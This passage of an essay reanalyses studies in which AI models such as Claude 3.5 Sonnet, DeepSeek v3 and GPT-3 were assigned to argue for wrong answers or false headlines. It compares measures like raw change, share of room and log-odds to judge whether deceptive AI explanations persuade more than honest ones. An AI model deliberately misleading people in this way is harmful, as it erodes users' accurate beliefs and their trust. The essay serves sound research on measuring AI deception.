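Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) tested this with simulations in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*. For each combination of settings, they generated 10,000 artificial datasets with no real interaction and analysed them with ordinary linear regression. At the usual significance threshold, a sound test should wrongly report an interaction in about 5% of these datasets.

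Two models suited to the data kept the rate of false interactions at 5%: logistic regression for yes-or-no answers and Tobit regression for scales with a floor. Tobit regression treats a rating at the end of the scale as "this value or beyond". Linear regression did about as well on yes-or-no answers when half were "yes". When about 88% were "yes", it produced too many false interactions at every sample size from 250 to 1,000. It made similar errors on scales with a floor, even when the floor affected relatively few observations.

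Domingue and colleagues also derive an approximate size for the false interaction with yes-or-no outcomes. Its leading term is −⅛ × b₀ × b₁ × b₂, where b₀ is the baseline in log-odds and b₁ and b₂ are the effects of the two conditions. The term is zero at a baseline of 50%, and it grows in size as the baseline moves away from 50% or as either effect gets larger. The approximation becomes inaccurate near 0% and 100%.

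Larger samples reduce random variation but not the bias, so a false interaction becomes more statistically significant. With the headline study's 6,000 ratings, even a modest bias could give a very small p-value. Danry and colleagues used linear regression and assumed normally distributed errors with constant variance. Absolute changes fit this assumption poorly, since they cannot be negative and a preset slider can produce many exact zeros. Domingue and colleagues point out that the estimate itself is wrong, so standard errors that allow for unequal variance would not remove the bias.

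Šimkovic and Träuble found less cause for concern about false interactions. They simulated data from six types of distribution, and the standard test mostly did not report interactions that weren't there. The exceptions came from two of the distributions, when the floor effect was weak. More often, floors and ceilings hid real differences by shrinking them towards zero, and the tests detected fewer interactions as the floor effect grew stronger. The two sets of simulations used different distributions and effect sizes, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that a ceiling or floor can produce a false interaction but does not always do so. Shrinkage also matters for comparing explanations, because if it affects honest explanations more than deceptive ones, the experimenter will see a smaller effect for the honest ones.

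### What compression predicts

A ceiling effect is easy to propose after the fact, so it needs testing too. Šimkovic and Träuble discuss a dispute over a 2008 experiment by the psychologist Simone Schnall, in which people judged moral transgressions less harshly after seeing words related to cleanliness. A replication found no such difference. Schnall argued that ratings in the replication were too close to the top of the scale for an effect to show up. Other researchers disagreed and proposed at least six analyses.

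Šimkovic and Träuble fitted a model for ordered ratings to both studies, then simulated an effect as large as the original at different distances from the ceiling. The effect would still have been detectable at the levels of the replication's six items. A second model gave the same result for every item except the most extreme one. The replication had a stronger ceiling effect than the original, but probably not one strong enough to explain why it did not find the effect.

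Researchers can test a deceptive advantage in the same way, because compression predicts its direction and rough size. Suppose people start out 80% sure of a true claim and an honest explanation raises this to 91.6%. A deceptive explanation of equal strength would lower belief to about 59.5%, and compression would account for the whole difference in points. If the deceptive explanation instead lowers belief to 40%, it shifts log-odds by about 1.8, compared with 1.0 for the honest explanation, and most of the extra persuasion remains after the correction. If it lowers belief only to 65%, it produces the larger change in points (15 against 11.6) but the smaller one in log-odds (about 0.8 against 1.0).

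These conclusions depend on the assumption that beliefs move in equal steps of log-odds. If people instead move by equal numbers of points until they reach the end of the scale, a fall to 59.5% would be evidence of a real deceptive advantage. Testing claims with different starting beliefs can help separate the two possibilities. When people start out only 20% sure of a true claim, compression should give the honest explanation the larger effect, raising belief by 20.5 points while an equally strong deceptive one lowers it by 11.6. If deceptive explanations still produce the larger changes on such claims, compression cannot be the reason.

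## Ways of measuring persuasion and the answers they give

Honest and deceptive persuasion can be compared by compliance, raw change, change as a share of the room left to move, or change in log-odds. Each measure assumes something different about how people change their minds, so the same data can make honest persuasion look stronger on one measure and deceptive persuasion look stronger on another. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, published enough figures from a quiz experiment to calculate all four.

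### A quiz with paid persuaders

In February 2025, the researchers recruited 1,242 Americans on Prolific and randomly chose 888 of them to take a quiz of ten two-option questions. Of these, 180 answered alone, 354 discussed each question in a short chat with Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 354 did so with another participant. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Liu and colleagues call these truthful and deceptive persuasion. Their truthful persuasion is an honest explanation given in a chat. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

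The researchers paid £10 bonuses, twice the basic fee, to the most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders.

The 54 questions came in three sets of 18. Trivia questions asked whether a statement was true, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. "Illusion" questions paired the right answer with an invented one, such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*. Forecasting questions asked, for example, whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks. Nobody knew those answers yet, so persuaders saw the recent trend instead of the answer.

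People who answered alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy was 82.4% when Claude argued for the correct answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. The four measures turn these results into different comparisons:

| Measure | Formula | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | answers on the persuader's side / all answers | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Raw change | change in accuracy towards the persuader's side | 12.2 points | 15.1 points |
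| Share of room | raw change / room to move | 41% | 22% |
| Log-odds change | change in ln(p/(1−p)) towards the persuader's side | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Liu and colleagues report the first two rows. The last two are calculations from their accuracy figures and do not appear in the paper.

The group that answered alone provides a baseline without anyone having to give a first answer. But its members could move on after 20 seconds, while people with a partner had to spend at least two minutes on each question. If the extra time helped them, it would add to the measured gain from honest partners and hide part of the loss from deceptive ones. Most of the questions test recall more than reasoning, so the effect is probably small.

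### Compliance

Compliance counts everyone who ends up on the persuader's side as persuaded. Claude scored almost twice as high on this measure when it argued for the truth as when it argued for a falsehood.

If persuasion is measured by compliance, the share of answers that match the one the persuader was assigned, even a persuader who said nothing would seem better at arguing for the truth. People get 70.2% of the questions right on their own, so compliance would be 70.2% when the persuader was assigned the correct answer and 29.8% when assigned the wrong one, a gap of 40.4 points. With Claude, 82.4% of answers were right after honest persuasion and 44.9% were wrong after deceptive persuasion, a gap of 37.5 points. Claude's arguments therefore narrowed the gap by 2.9 points, which is also how much more deceptive persuasion changed accuracy than honest persuasion did. The two measures disagree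 only because compliance doesn't subtract the share of answers that would have matched the assigned one without any persuasion.

The published compliance rates differ slightly from these figures because of the forecasting questions. On those questions, Liu and colleagues scored compliance against the recent trend and accuracy against what happened. The trend held for only 14 of the 18 questions, so on the other four someone could comply with honest persuasion and still be wrong.

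Compliance is a good measure for the paper's main question, whether Claude is more persuasive than a paid human. Both argued for the same answers to the same pool of questions, so the baseline of what people already knew affects both equally and does not explain the difference in overall compliance, which was 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with humans. The baseline does not cancel out when comparing arguments for the truth with arguments against it.

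### Raw change

Raw change is the final score minus the baseline. It measures the strength of persuasion only if a point is equally hard to gain anywhere on the scale, and compression and clipping make that unlikely.

In this experiment, the deceptive advantage in raw change is also too small to rule out chance. The gap is 2.9 points, with a standard error of about 3 points, estimated from the published standard deviations and group sizes. Even if ceilings were not a problem, these data would not show that Claude was better at deceiving.

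The result also depends on which questions the analyst includes. In a preregistered check, Liu and colleagues dropped every question that fewer than 10% or more than 90% of people got right alone. This removed 12 questions, all easy, and reversed the result. Honest persuasion now had the larger effect, raising accuracy by 15.3 points, while deceptive persuasion lowered it by 10.9. If all 54 questions carry equal weight, the two sets of results imply that on the 12 easy questions deceptive persuasion lowered accuracy by about 30 points and honest persuasion raised it by only one or two. Honest persuasion could not have raised accuracy by as much as ten points on any of these questions, because more than 90% of people already got them right alone.

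Dropping the forecasting questions has the opposite effect. The honest gain becomes about 14 points and the deceptive loss about 19. People are better at the remaining questions, so honest persuasion has less room to improve their answers. All these analyses use the same arguments from Claude and differ only in their mix of questions.

Liu and colleagues list the high baseline among their limitations and say it may partly explain why deceptive explanations had larger effects. They recommend using questions that people get right about half the time.

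### Share of room

Share of room divides each change by the largest change possible:

- honest: (82.4 − 70.2) / (100 − 70.2) = 41%
- deceptive: (70.2 − 55.1) / 70.2 = 22%

On the simplest reading, Claude persuaded 41% of the people who would have been wrong and misled 22% of those who would have been right. The 19-point gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

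Economists use the same idea under the name "persuasion rate". DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of studies on consumers, voters, donors and investors, give the formula

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do what the message asks, e_T and e_C are the shares that receive the message, and y_0 is the share that would act without any message. If mailers raise voter turnout by one percentage point, but only 10% of the treatment group received one and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. In the quiz, everyone assigned a persuader met one, so e_T − e_C is 1 and the formula reduces to share of room.

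The survey includes an experiment in which the choice of measure changed which group of customers appeared to respond more. A clothing retailer raised the number of catalogues it sent to some customers from 12 to 17. Purchases rose by 5% among frequent buyers and by 14% among infrequent ones. But the persuasion rate, the share of people who bought because of the extra catalogues among those who would otherwise have bought nothing, was higher for frequent buyers (7.0% against 4.3%).

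#### When some people move the other way

Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the probability that someone would act if they received the message, given that they would not act without it. They show that the usual formula equals this probability only under certain conditions, including that the message pushes nobody in the opposite direction.

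The other main criticism of the common measure concerns messages that reach only some people. Suppose 60% of the people a mailer reaches would not have voted without it, and half of those then vote. Turnout among the people reached rises by 30 points. If only 20% of the whole population would not have voted, dividing 30 by 20 gives an impossible persuasion rate of 150%. The published version of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* concludes that the common measure often overstates the true rate. The quiz avoids this problem because every quiz taker with a persuader took part in the chats.

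But it does not rule out backlash. Someone who distrusts their partner may reject a correct answer that they would have chosen alone. Jun and Lee (2024) show in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* that with backlash the ratio is only a lower bound, so the true rates could be higher than 41% and 22%, and could in principle be in the opposite order. However, for deceptive persuasion to reach even 41%, Claude's arguments for the wrong answer would have to drive almost half of the people who would otherwise have chosen it to the right one, which seems unlikely.

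#### Who counts as persuadable

A more serious problem is that share of room treats everyone who starts with the other answer as persuadable. Some people who choose the right answer know it, while others have guessed. Suppose people either know an answer or guess at random between two options. To get 70.2% right, they must know 40.4% of the answers and guess the other 59.6%, getting half of the guesses right. If people who know the answer never change it, deceptive persuasion can mislead only the lucky guessers, who give 29.8% of the answers, and honest persuasion can correct the unlucky guessers, who give another 29.8%. Under these assumptions, Claude corrected 41% of the unlucky guesses and overturned 51% of the lucky ones, so deceptive persuasion was more effective.

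The results on easy questions are evidence against this extreme version, in which only people who are guessing can be persuaded. If more than 90% of people get a question right alone, fewer than 20% can be guessing, so deceptive persuasion should never push accuracy below 80%. The implied loss of about 30 points takes it well below that. Evidently, many people who reliably choose *The Scream* over *The Ballet of the Swan* can still be swayed by a confident partner. The share of persuadable people whom Claude misled is therefore probably between 22% and 51%, a range that includes the honest figure of 41%.

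#### Weight on advice

Psychologists who study advice apply a similar formula to individuals. A person makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then revises their own. The weight on advice is

(revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives an example in which someone first answers 150, receives the advice 163 and settles on 155. That person has moved 5/13, or 0.38, of the way to the advice. If an AI's verdict of "true" counts as advice to choose the top of the scale, the same calculation gives one person's share of room, the fraction of the distance to the top that they moved.

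Himmelstein and Budescu note that the average weight people give to advice is usually between 0.2 and 0.3. They model people as declining the advice, adopting it completely or compromising. An average of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or that 30% of people adopted it and the rest ignored it.

If people either adopt the AI's verdict completely or ignore it, and equally good arguments win the same proportion of adopters, share of room gives the same result from any starting belief and would be a better measure than log-odds change. If people instead shift their beliefs by equal steps of log-odds, share of room over-corrects. In the earlier example of equal one-unit pushes from 80% belief, the honest explanation covers 58% of its room and the deceptive one only 26%, so correcting for deception's unfair advantage gives honesty a larger one.

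Research on advice gives another reason to expect over-correction. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reviews earlier studies, which agree that people give less weight to advice that is further from their own first estimate. The deceptive verdict is usually further from the starting belief than the honest one. If the same pattern applies to AI explanations, deceptive ones will get less weight simply because of that distance, and dividing by the distance would not remove the influence of the starting belief.

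The ratio is also unstable near the end of the scale. If someone who starts at 4.9 moves up to 5 after an honest explanation, their share of room is 100%, and if they move down to 4.8, it is −100%. After a deceptive explanation, a 0.1-point move from 4.9 is less than 3% of the room. People who start at 5 have no room to move up, so their honest ratio is undefined and the analyst has to leave them out. In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) argue that such ratios cause several measurement problems and propose estimating the weights by regression instead.

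#### Normalized gain

Physics teachers have argued for years about the same formula, which they call normalized gain. It divides the improvement in a test score by the largest improvement possible. In an example from the physicist Richard Hake, a class that improves from 40% to 60% has gained 20 of a possible 60 points, a normalized gain of 0.33. Hake traces the formula to a 1949 work on mass communication by the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues.

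Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, argued that normalized gain favours classes that start with high scores. Such a bias would favour honest explanations, because people's beliefs usually start closer to the true end of the scale. In a reply, Coletta and Steinert attributed the apparent bias to variables missing from the analysis and gave five examples in which it did not appear. Students with high first scores may, for instance, learn faster. The same ambiguity affects persuasion studies, because people who already lean towards the truth may respond differently to arguments.

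PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, points out that the formula assumes no losses, although students often do worse on the second test, perhaps because some guessed correctly the first time. The guide also distinguishes the gain of the averages from the average of the gains, which can differ greatly. Suppose one person's rating moves from 4.5 to the maximum of 5 and another's stays at 2. Their individual gains are 100% and 0%, which average 50%. But their average rating rises from 3.25 to 3.5, only 14% of the possible increase. The quiz results allow us to calculate only the gain of the averages, since the baseline comes from other people.

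### Switching rates

If people answer before and after the AI's advice, an analyst can count directly how many switch. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two rates:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer

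Subtracting the second rate from 100% gives the share of cases in which wrong advice misled people, which can be compared with the first rate. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person already agreed with the AI, because agreeing at the end does not show whether the advice had any effect.

The researchers tested the measure with 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was a simple text classifier, and the researchers chose reviews so that the classifier was right on half of them. One group saw only the classifier's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it.

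| What people saw | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 29.6% | 28.1% |
| Verdict with highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.5% |

Without an explanation, people were about equally likely to follow the AI's right and wrong answers. Highlighting increased switching to right answers by 9.3 points (p = 0.05) and switching to wrong ones by 2.4 (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often. This conclusion goes a little too far, because each average has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between the two increases is only slightly larger than its standard error.

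*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that, compared with explanations based on features of the case, explanations with examples made people more likely to switch to right answers but less likely to resist wrong advice. Analysts need both rates, since either one alone would show only the benefit or only the harm of using examples.

Switching rates have some of the same weaknesses as share of room. People who are initially right are often more confident than people who are initially wrong, so equal rates do not imply equally strong arguments. Some people would also change a guess on a second attempt without any advice. Asking for a first answer can also affect the second. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that it may have anchored people to their own judgment and made them less likely to switch to right answers. The quiz avoids this by using a separate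 control group, but it can't show which individuals switched.

### Log-odds change

On the log-odds scale, Claude's honest and deceptive arguments come out almost equal:

- honest: ln(0.824/0.176) − ln(0.702/0.298) = 1.54 − 0.86 = 0.69
- deceptive: ln(0.702/0.298) − ln(0.551/0.449) = 0.86 − 0.20 = 0.65

From a baseline accuracy of 70.2%, equal shifts of 0.67 in log-odds in opposite directions would give accuracies of 82.2% with honest explanations and 54.7% with deceptive ones, both within half a percentage point of the observed results. If log-odds are the right scale, equally strong arguments would be expected to produce both the larger raw change for deceptive explanations and the larger share of the possible change for honest ones.

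In the paper's preregistered logistic regression, the log-odds of a correct answer were 1.53 higher under honest than under deceptive persuasion when Claude was the persuader, and 0.91 higher when the persuader was human. This shows that Claude had more influence than people did. But the regression compares the two conditions with each other rather than with the baseline, so it does not test whether honest persuasion raised accuracy as much as deceptive persuasion lowered it.

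An analyst who uses log-odds change assumes that an argument of a given strength always adds the same amount on this scale. Small differences in accuracy near 0% or 100% also produce large changes in log-odds. An increase from 60% to 62% adds 0.08, while an increase from 94% to 96% adds 0.43, so a small sampling error near 100% can decide the comparison. If people carelessly press the wrong button 3% of the time, accuracy cannot exceed 97%, however good the honest argument is. On a rating scale, someone who reports complete certainty has infinite log-odds. If that person then falls to 50%, an analyst who replaces 100% with 99% records a change of 4.6, and one who replaces it with 99.9% records 6.9.

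Pooling questions can also hide differences. Without the forecasting questions, accuracy was about 94% after honest persuasion and 60% after deceptive persuasion. The published changes of roughly 14 and 19 points imply a baseline of about 80%, so the change in log-odds is about 1.4 for honest persuasion and a little under 1.0 for deceptive persuasion. On questions with known answers, honest persuasion therefore has the larger effect in log-odds, although deceptive persuasion has the larger effect in percentage points, by a wider margin than when forecasts are included. The near-tie over all 54 questions comes partly from mixing facts that most people know with forecasts that people get right only about half the time.

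#### Signal detection

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. For AI advice, let H be the share of honest advice that people end up agreeing with and F the share of deceptive advice. Then

- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- bias: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. With Claude, H is 82.4% and F is 44.9%, so d′ is 1.06. People answering alone would have agreed with 70.2% of the correct advice and 29.8% of the incorrect advice, which also gives a d′ of 1.06. The bias moves from 0 without Claude to −0.40 with it. Claude made people more likely to agree with its advice but did not change their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

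Measuring discrimination on the z scale is nearly the same calculation as measuring log-odds change, but with a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Discrimination falls when deceptive persuasion has the larger effect on this scale and rises when honest persuasion does. The standard formulas assume that people's impressions of right and wrong advice vary by the same amount.

The distinction is useful because people can make better decisions without getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. If an AI is usually right, they can improve their results by following it more often. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell the two kinds of advice apart and act on the difference. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations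 raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish the two.

#### Ordinal models

Ordinal models apply the same approach to ratings with several levels. They assume that each person's opinion lies on a continuous scale, which cut-points divide into the available answers. "Probably true" then covers a range of opinions, and the top answer covers everything above the last cut-point. The analyst estimates how far an explanation shifted the underlying opinions, without assuming that the answers are evenly spaced.

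An ordinal model can allow for clipping, but it assumes a particular shape for the distribution of opinions and that people use the same cut-points before and after the explanation. It also can't recover much if nearly everyone chooses the top answer. With only two possible answers, there is one cut-point and the usual ordinal model becomes ordinary logistic regression, so for the quiz it would add nothing to log-odds change.

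### Other persuaders in the same quiz

Liu and colleagues ran a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The 185 people who answered alone got 75.3% right. Among the 374 who chatted with DeepSeek, accuracy was 83.6% after honest persuasion and 57.8% after deceptive persuasion. The table gives the honest result first in each cell and includes the paid human persuaders from the original quiz.

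| Persuader | Compliance | Raw change (points) | Share of room | Log-odds change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% / 45.7% | 12.2 / 15.1 | 41% / 22% | 0.69 / 0.65 |
| Paid humans | 85.1% / 35.4% | 7.8 / 7.8 | 26% / 11% | 0.41 / 0.35 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% / 34.7% | 8.3 / 17.5 | 34% / 23% | 0.51 / 0.80 |

DeepSeek's compliance rates cover only the trivia and illusion questions. As before, the last two columns are calculations from the published accuracy figures.

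Compliance and share of room favour honest persuasion for all three persuaders. Raw change favours deception for both AI models and is tied for humans. Log-odds change is close to even for Claude and humans but favours deception for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's advantage when deceptive is 9.2 points in raw change, nearly three times its standard error, but the advantage of 0.29 in log-odds is only about one and a half times its standard error and could be due to chance. The different questions may also have contributed, since people can be easier to mislead about investment funds than about the capital of Australia.

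### Which measure answers which question

Raw change measures harm and benefit in the setting of the experiment. It shows how many more answers are wrong because of deceptive persuasion, and a reader who cares about that number has no reason to correct for the ceiling. It can also show how often an AI would have to argue for the correct answer to do more good than harm. The gains and losses balance at 55% of the time with Claude's results and 68% with DeepSeek's. Both figures assume that people stay equally willing to follow the advice as its reliability changes, but in the quiz people became less willing to follow the AI after seeing it argue for answers they were sure were wrong.

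Jun and Lee's 2024 paper defines a "backward" persuasion rate for assigning responsibility. Among people who took the action a message promoted, it is the share who would not have done so without the message. After Claude's deceptive persuasion, 44.9% of answers were wrong, and 15.1 of those percentage points were due to the persuasion, so Claude was responsible for about a third of the wrong answers. By the same calculation, it was responsible for only 15% of the right answers after honest persuasion. These rates favour deception, even though they come from the same data as the 41% and 22%, because most people who answered correctly after honest persuasion would have done so without it.

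Share of room and switching rates estimate how often an argument wins over people who are still open to persuasion. This is useful to a health campaign trying to reach the remaining doubters. It is less suitable for comparing honest with deceptive explanations, because the people an honest explanation could win over differ in how much they know from those a deceptive one could.

The claim that AI is better at arguing for falsehoods concerns the strength of the arguments. Log-odds change, signal detection and ordinal models come closest to measuring that strength, but each depends on an assumed curve relating opinions to answers. When starting beliefs are far from the middle, analysts should show how much their results depend on the curve. Jun and Lee make a similar check in their study of a Chinese curriculum reform. To estimate how students would have answered without the new curriculum,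 they assume that different groups' answers would have followed parallel trends. They apply this assumption first to the percentages and then to their log-odds, and report the persuasion rates from both.

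## The news-headline result recalculated

The headline study's published averages are enough to calculate raw change, share of room and log-odds change. On true headlines, deceptive explanations produced the larger change by all three measures. On false headlines, which type of explanation produced the larger change depends on the measure.

Of the columns below, Danry and colleagues report only the raw changes in their papers. The other two are calculated from their figures. Both calculations use a starting rating of 1.98 for false headlines and 3.265 for true ones, each the average of the two estimates derived earlier. For the log-odds, the formula (rating − 1) / 4 first turns each average rating into a proportion. For example, a rating of 1.98 becomes 0.245, which gives log-odds of ln(0.245/0.755) = −1.126.

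| Headline and explanation | Raw change | Share of room | Log-odds change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, honest | 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.98 = 40% | −1.126 − (−1.715) = 0.59 |
| False, deceptive | 0.68 | 0.68 / 3.02 = 23% | −0.364 − (−1.126) = 0.76 |
| True, honest | 0.54 | 0.54 / 1.735 = 31% | 0.812 − 0.267 = 0.55 |
| True, deceptive | 0.94 | 0.94 / 2.265 = 42% | 0.267 − (−0.663) = 0.93 |

In points, deceptive explanations have about 1.7 times the effect of honest ones. In log-odds, the ratio is still 1.7 for true headlines but only 1.3 for false ones. As a share of the room available for change, the deceptive effect is still larger for true headlines, though by a smaller margin, while the honest effect is much larger for false headlines.

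### How much of the gap the scale explains

If deceptive explanations of false headlines had been as strong as honest ones, with a log-odds change of 0.59, they would have raised the average rating by 0.50 points, from 1.98 to 2.48. Honest explanations lowered it by 0.37 points, from 1.98 to 1.61. Compression alone would therefore produce a gap of about 0.13 points, a little under half of the published 0.29.

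The same calculation for true headlines gives a gap of only 0.04 points out of the published 0.40. True headlines started near the middle of the scale, where compression has little effect.

Comparing shares of the available room gives a larger correction. If deceptive explanations of true headlines had covered 31% of their room, as honest ones did, they would have lowered ratings by 0.70 points. By this measure, unequal room accounts for about 0.16 of the 0.40-point deceptive advantage. On false headlines, covering 40% of the room would have raised ratings by 1.2 points, but deceptive explanations raised them by only 0.68. Unequal room therefore explains between a tenth and two-fifths of the deceptive advantage on true headlines, and from just under half to more than all of it on false ones.

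The correction also means that the result on false headlines could more easily be due to chance. The 0.29 has a published standard error of 0.10, and subtracting 0.13 leaves 0.16, only about one and a half standard errors above zero. On true headlines, 0.36 remains, with a standard error of 0.08. These comparisons are rough at best, because the standard errors are for the raw change and the amounts subtracted are themselves estimates. There are also only 11 false headlines, and clustered standard errors, which allow for similarity between answers about the same headline, tend to be too small with so few headlines.

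### A similar gap without any explanations

Some participants saw only labels, with no argument attached. If wrong labels also moved these people further than correct ones, the quality of GPT-3's reasons cannot be the cause. Comparing this group's final ratings with the starting ratings used above gives the effect of each label. These figures are also calculated from the published tables.

| Headline | Correct label | Wrong label | Wrong label's advantage | Deceptive explanation's advantage |
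|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| True | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

On true headlines, about three-quarters of the deceptive advantage appeared even when the AI gave no reasons. Compression doesn't explain this label-only advantage, since the wrong label also had a larger effect in log-odds (0.66, against 0.37 for the correct one). On false headlines, the two labels had almost equal effects in log-odds (0.50 against 0.46), which is the pattern compression would produce with equally persuasive labels.

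An error of 0.1 in the starting rating changes the label advantages by 0.2. The extra advantage from adding explanations, 0.18 points on false headlines and 0.10 on true ones, does not depend on the starting rating as long as the two groups started alike. Judging by the standard errors of related coefficients (0.06 to 0.12), neither figure is clearly different from zero. Danry and colleagues have good evidence that adding reasons made wrong verdicts more persuasive, but much weaker evidence that GPT-3's reasons helped wrong verdicts more than correct ones.

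### What the averages hide

The log-odds of an average rating differs from the average of people's log-odds, and the difference could be large here. Suppose half the participants initially rate a false headline 1 and the other half rate it 3, for an average of 2. An honest explanation can lower only the 3s, so to produce an average drop of 0.39 it must lower them by 0.78, a change of 0.82 in log-odds.

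The average rise of 0.68 after a deceptive explanation could be distributed among people in different ways. If everyone rises by 0.68, the people who started at 3 shift by 0.71 in log-odds, less than after the honest explanation. If the people who started at 1 don't move, those at 3 must rise by 1.36 points, or 1.66 in log-odds, which is twice as much as after the honest explanation. The published averages are equally consistent with both cases.

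In the appendix, the second column of the table of final ratings is headed "Trivia Items", but it has 6,000 observations, which is the number for headlines. Its constant is 0.35, which can't be an average rating on a scale from 1 to 5. The column might instead show how far headline ratings moved towards the truth. If so, honest explanations improved ratings by 0.35 points on false headlines and 0.53 on true ones, and deceptive explanations worsened them by 0.44 and 0.67. The advantage of deceptive explanations would then shrink to 0.09 and 0.14 points.

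A problem with that reading is that undoing those changes puts the starting ratings for honest and deceptive explanations 0.24 points apart on false headlines and 0.21 apart on true ones, much more than chance should produce in a sample this large. Undoing the changes used in the recalculation gives differences of 0.04 and 0.07, which are far closer to what chance should produce. But what the column measures is still unclear.

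### A better analysis of the same data

The individual ratings would resolve most of this, and they are public. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues' GitHub repository, *deceptive-ai*, lists the raw ratings, a processed version, the correct verdict for each statement and the analysis notebooks. The licence allows anyone to reuse them. Danry and colleagues also archived a copy on the research-data repository Zenodo, and their papers link to a third copy on ResearchBox through an address with a passcode for peer reviewers.

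There is little sign that anyone has reanalysed the data. The GitHub project has one fork (a copy made by another user) and no open issues. The release dates from July 2023, when the study's abstract did not yet compare deceptive explanations with honest ones, so the notebooks may not include that comparison, though it would not take long to rebuild.

An analyst could start with people whose first rating was between 2.5 and 3.5. Their ratings had roughly equal room to rise or fall, so the raw changes after honest and deceptive explanations would be easier to compare. However, people who rated a false headline near the midpoint may be unusually credulous or uninformed, so the result might not hold for everyone else.

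Adjusting for starting belief in the usual way would not correct for the difference in room to move between the two conditions. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* regressed the change towards the AI's side on the condition and each person's starting belief. This corrects for chance differences in starting belief between conditions, but those were tiny in the headline study, so the adjustment would leave the 0.29 and the 0.40 almost unchanged.

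An ordinal model of the individual ratings would deal with this more directly. In the logistic version, the chance that a rating is at or below level k is

P(rating ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − c_k))

where b is the person's underlying opinion and c_k is the cut-point between level k and the next level up. The opinion before the AI's feedback has three parts: the person's general tendency to believe headlines, the headline's general plausibility, and that person's particular view of that headline. The opinion afterwards is

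b_after = b_before + d × (β + δ × D)

d is +1 if the AI argues that the headline is true and −1 if it argues that it is false. D is 1 for a deceptive explanation and 0 for an honest one. β is the strength of an honest explanation, and δ is the deceptive advantage. The analyst would estimate β and δ separately for true and false headlines. The ratings before and after the explanation must use the same cut-points, because the first ratings show where opinions started.

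The model should also let the effect of an explanation vary between people and between headlines. Each headline had only one honest and one deceptive text, so a few unusually good or bad texts could give one type an advantage. With 11 false headlines, even thousands of ratings may be weak evidence of how well deceptive explanations would work on other false news.

The preset slider probably left many second ratings identical to the first, which this model would not predict. One solution is to model whether a person moved the slider separately from where they moved it. That would also test the claim in the CHI paper's title that deceptive explanations change beliefs "more often".

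With steps of 0.1, the slider has 41 possible values, so some analysts would prefer to treat it as continuous. Beta regression does this for responses between 0 and 1, but the standard version cannot handle answers exactly at either end. *Extended-support beta regression for [0, 1] responses* (2024) and *Scale-Location-Truncated Beta Regression* (2025) describe versions that can. In the truncated version, the result can depend slightly on how the analyst stretches and shifts the scale, so it is worth trying several settings. If δ stays positive for false headlines under both ordinal and beta models, the scale is probably not what produces the advantage for those headlines.

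### Why the earlier study found no difference

In the earlier study, whose title calls deceptive systems "just as convincing" as honest ones, Danry and colleagues collected 1,792 judgments from 128 people. Their two-by-two design varied whether the explanation was honest or deceptive and whether it was presented as coming from an AI system or a human fact-checker. Participants rated each headline before and after the explanation, and the outcome was weighted accuracy, a score from 0 to 100%. The supposed source made no significant difference to accuracy or trust.

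Averaging the published figures over true and false headlines allows the direct comparison that the group did not make:

| Measure | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, before and after | 57.9% to 81.6% | 57.9% to 33.7% |
| Raw change | 23.7 points | 24.2 points |
| Share of room | 56% | 42% |
| Log-odds change | 1.17 | 0.99 |

"Just as convincing" is a fair description of the raw changes, but the other two measures favour honest explanations.

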